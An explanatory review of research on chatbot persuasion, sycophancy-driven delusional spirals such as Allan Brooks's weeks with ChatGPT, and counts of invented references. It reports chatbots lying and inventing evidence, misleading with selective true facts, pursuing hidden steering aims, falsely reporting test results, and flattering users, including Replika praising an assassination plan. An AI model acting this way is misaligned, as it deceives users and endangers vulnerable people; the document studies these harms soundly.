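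Most of the effect faded with time. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A lasting shift of about 2 points from a conversation of about 15 minutes is small for an individual, but it would matter more if many people had such conversations, or had them often.

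In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. When participants received a new offer about four and a half months later, there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

### The same theory, argued for and against

An opinion about housing or immigration policy is usually neither true nor false, so these experiments can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Four experiments from 2026 tested this with conspiracy theories. The researchers had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory with a chatbot that was instructed to argue either for or against it.

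One participant discussed chemtrails, the theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain secretly sprayed chemicals. The participant initially rated their belief at 49 out of 100. The chatbot argued for the theory and invented evidence for it, and the rating rose to 99. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the rating fell to 10.

In the first three experiments, participants had to describe a theory they were unsure about, and a language model screened their descriptions to exclude firm believers and firm sceptics. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. Participants could send the chatbot up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

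Most people changed their beliefs much less than the chemtrails participant did. The table gives the average results of those experiments, all of which used GPT-4o. An AI model with web search scored the accuracy of the individual claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Accuracy of its claims for the theory (0 to 100) | Accuracy of its claims against the theory (0 to 100) |
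|---|---|---|---|
| With most safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 70 | 79 |
| With OpenAI's usual safeguards | 11.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| With usual safeguards and a truth constraint | 4.83 points | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to lie. OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference to how well it promoted the theories. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by about as much as arguing for it raised belief, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. But the chatbot produced very large changes of mind more often when it argued against a theory, so the truth may have had an advantage in extreme cases.

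Someone who starts at a rating of 50 can move equally far in either direction, so this comparison is fairer than the one in Danry and colleagues' work on false explanations, where false verdicts may have had more room to change people's ratings. But these three experiments had no neutral control group. If answering the question twice generally raised people's ratings, promoting a theory would look more effective than it was, and refuting one would look less effective.

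The participants chose their own theories, and the screening used the everyday meaning of "conspiracy theory". Topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, election fraud and the origins of COVID-19. Some versions of these theories are less clearly false than chemtrails, so a participant whose belief rose did not necessarily become more mistaken.

### More falsehood did not mean more persuasion

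In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, about twice the share among claims against them. The conversations give little evidence that the chatbot succeeded because it was free to invent things. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points, almost the same as the average for the whole experiment. In the corresponding quarter of the second experiment, belief rose by 9.7 points, a little below that experiment's average.

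The comparison isn't random, because a theory with more real evidence gives the chatbot more true things to say and may be easier to believe. Still, if the chatbot persuaded people mainly through false claims, conversations with few of them should have changed people's minds much less.

The fourth experiment used newer models from several companies, with their standard safeguards in place and with instructions that permitted lying. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, and belief fell among the people who talked to it. Again, models that made a higher share of false claims were not reliably more persuasive.

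In one of the 2025 political experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Yet GPT-4.5 moved opinions by roughly 10 points and Llama by roughly 6.

GPT-5.2's refusals are the most encouraging of these results, because they came from the model as OpenAI supplied it. The results from the other three models show that developers have to train a model to refuse, even if it is recent or capable.

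### When the chatbot may use only true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had without lying or inventing evidence, even when the theory it was arguing for was false. Under this constraint, its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 11 points, roughly as much as without it, while its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.83 points.

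Part of the drop came from refusals. GPT-4o had generally complied when it wasn't required to be truthful, but with that requirement it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it often began by advocating the theory, then introduced accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in such conversations.

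The average for the remaining 85% must therefore have been higher than 4.83. If x is the rise in those conversations,

0.854x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.83

so x is about 8.1 points. By this estimate, the constraint reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 8 even when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, and the refusals account for the rest of the fall. (The researchers report a larger reduction among the compliant conversations, of 67% from the second experiment, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.)

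The researchers also compared the two sides using only theories that GPT-4o would argue both for and against under the constraint. Arguing against them was still 3.2 points more effective. The plausible range is 0.2 to 6.1 points, so the advantage of truth could be substantial or negligible.

The researchers infer that GPT-4o must have been able to identify the false claims, because a simple instruction was enough to make it avoid most of them. That is plausible for well-known conspiracy theories, since the model's training text contains many debunkings of them. But the instruction may instead have made the model keep to familiar facts without examining each claim. Either way, the same instruction should help less with obscure journal articles, because a model with no reliable record of which references exist can't identify the invented ones and leave them out.

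### Misleading with true statements

A chatbot can leave someone with a false belief while making only accurate claims. It can stress suggestive facts, omit the context that would explain them, or put two true statements side by side so that they seem connected. Psychologists call this paltering, and the researchers think it explains why GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories under the truth constraint.

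In an invented example, a chatbot argues that chemtrails are real by pointing out that governments have paid for aircraft to seed clouds, and that the US Army once released chemical particles over American cities without telling the residents. Both statements are true, but neither is evidence that airliners are spraying anything. A listener who already suspects a secret programme may still take them as evidence.

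Looking up each claim would not expose the problem, because each would prove true. The listener would have to ask what the claims leave out and whether they would be just as true if the theory were false, which people find hard. In the single-answer experiments, when the headline was true, Danry and colleagues could not detect any effect of whether an explanation logically supported its verdict.

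Software that looks for manipulative language may not help much either. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. For example, a participant who asked whether mental health apps work might get a chatbot that steered them towards paid products. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices.

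The researchers then applied four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion, but the scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models used to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5, though some consistently overestimated it and others consistently underestimated it. The poor results may be partly because the researchers measured the size of each change but ignored its direction, so a person who resisted the chatbot and moved the other way counted the same as a person who gave in.

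### Corrections and social media posts

The chemtrails participant's return from 99 to 10 was an extreme case of a common pattern. In the first three experiments, everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory then talked to one that corrected it, and on average they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

These corrections took place under unusually good conditions. The researchers first told participants that the chatbot might have given them false information, and checked that they had understood. The correcting chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and was instructed to rebut each false claim in its first message. The correction came immediately, before participants could repeat the claims to anyone or build on them. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they now knew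 what the researchers considered true. A user whose chatbot makes an unintended error gets none of this help unless they become suspicious and look elsewhere.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, members of the same team reported that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article in 2026. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset had made some values hard to reproduce, and that the researchers then found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently.

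The researchers had reported the problem to the journal themselves. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that their reanalysis gave results of similar size, though the journal was still evaluating it. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, said that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The 2026 experiments also support the basic result with new data, so it looks safe even if particular figures change.

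Participants wrote mock social media posts after talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots that argued against the theory greatly improved the posts, while those that argued for it had little effect on the posts even though they raised belief. Perhaps people will privately entertain a theory they would be embarrassed to promote in public. If that holds outside a survey, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less than the rise in belief suggests. But the posts were not real, and people can act on a belief without posting about it.

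### Which chatbot people preferred, and who was easiest to move

It is unclear whether participants thought better of the chatbot that misled them. When the researchers analysed each experiment separately, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that refuted them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The pooled analysis conflicts with these results on which chatbot participants rated better. A preference for the misleading chatbot would be worrying because people tend to return to sources they like.

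Participants might also prefer the chatbot that promotes a theory simply because its arguments are less familiar. Someone who is unsure about the theory may have already seen the case against it, for instance in news reports. This chatbot also has less reason to contradict a participant who is inclined to believe the theory.

People who endorsed conspiracy theories in general were harder to talk out of a particular one, relative to how easily the chatbot could talk them into it. This was the only characteristic with a consistent effect across the first three experiments. Political views mattered only in the first. Trust in AI made no consistent difference, so distrusting chatbots may not protect a user from one that keeps supplying arguments. Danry and colleagues had found that trusting people were more likely to follow wrong labels given without explanation, but participants in a long conversation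 have much more than a label to judge by.

In the political experiments, people who disagreed at the start changed their opinions most. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions in 2025 shifted opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among participants who had initially disagreed. This is partly because someone who starts at 20 has more room to rise than someone who starts at 70. In the contest with humans, 48% of the initial opponents who talked to the AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

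### From instructed persuasion to an invented reference

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, and in the conspiracy experiments the first instructions permitted them to lie. The chatbots therefore argued for one conclusion throughout, but a chatbot that hallucinates does not necessarily do so. The results apply more closely to ordinary use when the user chooses the side, as Schwartz did by repeatedly asking for cases that supported one side.

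The conspiracy experiments also deliberately left out people with settled views. The average participant in the first one moved by 13.6 points, which from a starting point of 50 would mean a final rating of 63.6. In terms of odds, that is a change from 1 to

63.6 ÷ 36.4 = 1.75

If the same arguments multiplied the odds by the same factor for someone who started at 5, the odds would rise from 0.053 to 0.092 and the rating to about 8, a change of 3 points instead of nearly 14. People don't update this neatly, and a confident sceptic may dismiss the arguments entirely. The figures from these experiments apply best to subjects on which people have heard both sides but are still undecided.

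The experiments also did not isolate the effect of invented references. The automated checks grouped made-up studies with wrong dates and exaggerated statistics as inaccurate claims. The chemtrails participant received invented evidence, arguments, true statements and replies to their own messages, and any of these might have produced the rise to 99. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a fabricated reference could persuade simply by adding another claim to the conversation. To test whether it has any further effect, researchers would need to give all participants the same claims in the same order, with fabricated references for some and no references for others.

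## False beliefs built up over long conversations, 2025 to 2026

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what the chatbot would argue for, and most conversations lasted only minutes. During 2025, journalists began reporting on people who had talked to a chatbot for days or weeks and come to believe something extraordinary, although nobody had set out to convince them of it. The press called this "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that this is not a clinical diagnosis. People use the term both for new delusions and for existing ones that deepen.

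### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, believed he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. The New York Times analysed the transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to more than 3,000 pages, and DT Next republished its reconstruction as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In 300 hours of conversation, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

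On May 6 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and soon described his vague idea about numbers that change over time as "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

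ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and proposed ways to test it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how ChatGPT guided Brooks through running code on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable load into a limited space. Brooks had no training in programming and did not understand what the code did. ChatGPT then suggested cryptography. It began by writing real programs, but when these made little progress, it falsely told Brooks that he had broken the encryption that protects payments and private messages. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the newspaper consulted, said that the work mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones, and that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

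At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many security specialists. One mathematician at a US agency replied and asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and later that at least one security agency was probably watching him. This explanation made the lack of replies seem to support the theory, when it should have weakened his belief. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT listed reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

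### More than 50 reality checks

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. On May 13 he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role-playing loop" and whether the discovery existed only inside their conversation. It denied both and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real".

Fifty assurances are worth little more than one if they all come from the same model continuing the same story. In the earlier example of a lawyer checking a court case, one "yes" multiplied the odds by only 95 ÷ 90. Someone who started at 50% and mistook 50 such answers for independent ones would multiply them by

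(95 ÷ 90)⁵⁰ ≈ 15

and end up about 94% sure, having learned almost nothing.

Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, led Brooks to give up the belief, but only on the second attempt. According to Milton, Brooks had already described the theory to Gemini in leading terms, and it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On May 24 he started a new chat and asked about it neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini replied that the chance of such a discovery being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and that ChatGPT had not run the tests it described. For half an hour Brooks copied each chatbot's answers to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that it was all fake. It added that it had reported itself to OpenAI and that "someone real" was reviewing the case. Brooks also complained to the company himself, and the first replies seemed to be automatic.

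The Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation to continue, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that models often reject their own false claims when someone asks about them separately. A second chatbot can be a useful check if it starts without the first one's story and the user does not say which answer they want.

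Reading about Brooks in the Times helped a man named James, who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot. He told NPR that within a few paragraphs he recognised what had happened to him.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, later ran automated classifiers on Brooks's transcript. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025), the figures come from a sample of 200 messages from a transcript of more than 5,000 exchanges.

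### How the chatbot's support comes to look independent

Brooks's belief grew through a repeated cycle. He offered an idea and ChatGPT praised it. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT gave him a list of precedents or a test result. He took these as evidence from outside the conversation and returned with a bolder idea.

Praise alone had not convinced Brooks, so he kept asking for proof. A reported test result is more persuasive than praise because it seems to come from the program that ran the test, and Brooks could not tell that the result was invented. Like Steven Schwartz, he had also thought of ChatGPT as an enhanced search engine. Its praise, too, may have counted for more than a person's would. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* observes that people discount a drinking companion who calls them a genius, but may take the same praise seriously from a machine they consider perfectly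 rational.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into many new conversations and refined it. The chatbot said that the text had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Getting the same personality each time may have seemed to the user like a successful replication of an experiment. But the pasted text described that personality, so a language model would tend to reproduce it whether or not anything had emerged.

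### Certainty without progress

A chatbot can make someone surer of a false belief without inventing anything, if it chooses examples that fit the belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model this with a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The user picks a hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot draws its next example, d, from the real world. A sycophantic one draws d as if h* were true. In both cases the user assumes that d came from the real world and updates:

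new belief in h ∝ p(d | h) × old belief in h

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and considers two rules equally likely. The narrow rule is "even numbers rising by 2", and the broad rule, which is the true one, is "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in five examples of the broad rule rises by 2. If the user proposes the narrow rule, the sycophantic chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. An example that rises by 2 is five times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the odds in favour of the narrow rule rise from 1:1 to 5:1. Two more such examples raise them to 25:1 and then 125:1.

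| Examples seen | Belief in the false rule, user who proposes it to a sycophantic chatbot | Average belief in the false rule, all users of a sycophantic chatbot | Average belief in the false rule, users of an unbiased chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

The average for the sycophantic chatbot stays at 50% because half the users happen to propose the true rule and grow surer of that. After one example, the average belief in the false rule is

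½ × 5/6 + ½ × (1/5 × 5/6 + 4/5 × 0) = ½

The value is zero because one example that doesn't rise by 2 rules out the narrow rule. So nearly everyone becomes certain, but no more of them are right than if they had never asked.

The user's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose its examples independently of their guess. A user who knew otherwise would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12, because the chatbot would have offered the same numbers under either rule.

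### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a well-known puzzle from 1960. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions:

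| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule, so the chatbots could mislead people without stating a falsehood. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised them enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery therefore didn't obviously mislead people more than the default behaviour did, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the tone.

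Some of the other comparisons are weak. The difference between contradicting and confirming sequences, 14.1% against 8.4%, could easily be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent in discovery rates, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's rate. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, so the average ratings may leave out some people who found the random sequences frustrating.

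It is also unclear whether the default result reflects sycophancy. GPT-5.1 may have chosen sequences to agree with people's guesses, or it may have produced the most obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, which would fit many of those guesses anyway. Comparing the sequences GPT-5.1 gave to people who had guessed different rules would help settle this. Batista and Griffiths suggest several causes of sycophancy, including training on human approval, but do not test them. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and the answer did not affect anyone's career or reputation.

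### When the user knows about the flattery

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), simulates users who start undecided between a true and a false claim and exchange 100 messages with a chatbot. At each turn the user states an opinion, and with a set probability the chatbot replies with whatever best supports that opinion, true or not. The researchers varied this probability, ran 10,000 conversations at each value, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

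With a completely sycophantic chatbot, this happened in half the conversations, and whether it happened depended on which opinion the user had expressed first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to choosing among true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The same was true of warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which let them estimate how far to trust it. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these informed users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

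These results show that a false belief can develop without any error in reasoning, but not how often this happens. The simulated users began by giving the false claim a 50% chance of being true, whereas few people think there is a 50% chance that they have broken the world's encryption. Real users can also consult other sources, which the simulation leaves out.

### Osler's argument that people hallucinate with AI

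In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that it is too simple to describe these cases as a machine passing falsehoods to a person. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain to the tools and people someone relies on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. The more he trusts the notebook, personalises it and keeps it at hand, the stronger the case for counting it as part of his memory.

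Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook. When asked for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot lists a museum that does not exist, and Otto "remembers" the museum and goes looking for it. In her view, the error has distorted Otto's remembering itself, because he uses the chatbot to remember. She calls such results distributed delusions.

Osler is more interested in errors that start with the user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had told his Replika chatbot, which he called Sarai, that he was an assassin. It said it was impressed, called his plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for developing the plan and a companion who seemed to share Chail's reality. People usually check what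 is real by asking others, and a chatbot can seem to provide that check while starting from the user's own account.

Brooks's case fits this description well. Much of his theory existed only in the transcript, in code he could not read, and ChatGPT also acted as a friend who took his side against his brother. But it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish a distributed delusion from one that a chatbot caused or encouraged. Osler accepts that readers can reject the framework and still agree that the falsehoods develop through interaction. She suggests that Sarai's approval helped turn Chail's belief into action, but says this is speculative. Psychiatrists judged that Chail was suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

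Osler doubts that fact-checking and better safeguards will solve the problem, because chatbots depend on users for information about their lives. A fact-check can show that the museum was invented, but no database records whether a user was the reasonable one in a family quarrel.

### How common such cases are

Estimates vary enormously because they count different things. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. An article from Santa Clara University discusses OpenAI's estimate of October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is

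0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The first figure excludes everyone who never contacted the group. The second includes people who were already ill and whose conversations did them no harm, so it does not measure how many people chatbots have deluded. Adler also warns that AI companies are more likely to publish analyses that make them look good.

Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large collection of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The review supports the view that such harm occurs, but it does not show how common it is among chatbot users in general.

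### Prior vulnerability and cause

Brooks had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought that his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. The way his belief ended favours the therapist's view. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, and Brooks gave his up within about half an hour of getting a clear answer he trusted. He had resisted his brother's doubts, but ChatGPT had helped him to explain those away. (He is now suing OpenAI, which gives him a reason to blame the chatbot, but the transcript does not depend on his memory.)

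In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a chatbot caused the delusions. According to Longreads, the first case described in a peer-reviewed journal concerned a woman with no previous history of psychosis, but that is true of anyone having a first episode. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the common themes, such as revelations about reality, resemble long-established kinds of delusion. Earlier technologies, including radio and television, shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots might sometimes do the same.

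Chat logs at least record the order of events. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported harm and had a language model label them. The model labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 37.5% as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so these rates don't show that sycophancy was unusually high in the harmful conversations. The label most relevant to Brooks's case, for chatbots that misrepresent what they can do, was also very unreliable. The model's agreement with human judges on it was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

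*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 users, largely recruited through the same channels, to test whether delusional messages from the user or the chatbot helped to predict later ones from the other. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but it faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The largest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average multiplied the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion by about 3, compared with about 1.5 for the chatbot's effect on the user.

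This suggests that a chatbot's consistency with itself can sustain a false belief at least as much as its agreement with the user. But the fact that some messages predict others doesn't prove that they cause them. If a conversation stays on one strange topic for an hour, messages from both sides will predict one another even if neither side changes anyone's mind. The labels also describe only what users wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A decisive experiment would have to encourage delusions in randomly chosen people for weeks, which no ethics board would allow.

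### Changes in newer models

In April 2025, shortly before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because users complained that it flattered them too much. It released GPT-5 in August and said one aim was to make it less sycophantic. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8% of the chats in their logs, still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but they had too little data to say whether it did so less often than GPT-4o. In the number puzzle, people who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour still became more confident, and most were wrong. Both models are now old, and neither study measures how often current ones would support a belief like Brooks's.

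Some users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner, and after the backlash OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier", according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. Osler expects commercial pressure towards warmer chatbots too, because companies profit when people keep talking to them.

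## Counting invented references in chatbot answers and published work, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have counted invented references in chatbots' answers since early 2023, and more recently in published papers, where they can mislead people who have never used a chatbot. Invented references are easier to count than false beliefs because researchers can check whether a cited work exists. Nobody knows how many people have built up a false belief with a chatbot over weeks of conversation, since beliefs are hard to observe.

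### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers in April 2023. The papers were of the kind American universities set for first-year students, on topics such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five scholarly sources per paper, then searched for all 636 cited works in databases, on publishers' websites and in the journals themselves. They counted a cited work as real if its title and authors nearly matched those of a real work, even when other details were wrong.

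GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. The improvement per paper was smaller, because GPT-4 cited more works:

GPT-3.5: 5.3 references × 0.55 = 2.9 invented per paper

GPT-4: 9.9 references × 0.18 = 1.8 invented per paper

Both models are long out of date, so these figures are useful mainly as a starting point.

Two years later Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether models invent more references on less familiar topics. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, and it invented 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, which is heavily studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. These results suggest that obscurity at least makes the problem worse, though Kalai and colleagues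 had doubted that it is the main reason models invent references.

The evidence that narrower questions produce more invented references is less clear. When Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, 46% of the references were invented, compared with 17% in a general review of the disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower review had the lower rate. GPT-4o wrote only one review of each type for each disorder, so a single bad answer could account for either result.

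Linardon and colleagues also followed the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented references. Of these, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked only that the link opened would have accepted those references.

### Newer models without web search

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compares ten models from seven developers, using 69,557 references in four fields. The share of references classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 across models, and from 26.6% in AI research to 50.1% in structural engineering across fields. GPT-5-mini had a much lower share than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher share than the older Claude Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

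These rates depend heavily on the matching threshold, because only references that scored at least 80 out of 100 counted as real. Another model searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were genuine. Counting all references in that range as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth.

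All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for classics. The published rates are 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classics. Both are well above the overall rate, so they can only cover part of the data.

None of the models gave a formal reference when given the same questions without a request for sources. But users who never ask for sources could still be misled. The software searched for features such as an author with a year, a journal name or a DOI, so it would probably have missed the study that ChatGPT described to Phil Davis, which had only an institution and a percentage.

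The newest broad figures come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models dating from March 2023 to May 2026 to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that did not appear in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

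The lowest rate, 10.2%, belonged to Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. Among the responses in which it did give one, the share of invented references was

10.2 ÷ (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the 10.2% figure measures how often a request produces an invented reference, while the 21.3% figure measures how often a reference it has given is invented. At the other extreme, the very small Ministral 3B invented 98.4%.

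Even when the work was real, the models often got its authors wrong, typically naming the right first author and then inventing the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct authors for only 28.7% of the real works it identified. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Models | Task | Share of invented references |
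|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Student papers on broad topics | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Student papers on broad topics | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviews of three mental disorders | 19.9% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Ten models | References in four fields | 41.7%, or 17.4% if near matches count as real |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | A source for one particular passage | 55.4%, or 35.3% for models from 2026 |

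The tests in this table set different tasks, so the results don't show that models have become worse since GPT-4. For a paper on Stonehenge, GPT-4 could cite any well-known book. The models in the 2026 biomedical test had to find a source for one particular passage, and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference. Some of those 50 may have no suitable real source.

An average over many models also depends on which ones the researchers include. Topaz and colleagues tested several small models that few people would choose for research, and these raise the average. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable. In these, newer models usually do better, with exceptions such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

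### What web search changes

*NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited against the country's statutes. When given a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two from DeepSeek invented few or no sections. Models that seldom used the tool did much worse. Qwen3-8B, for example, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

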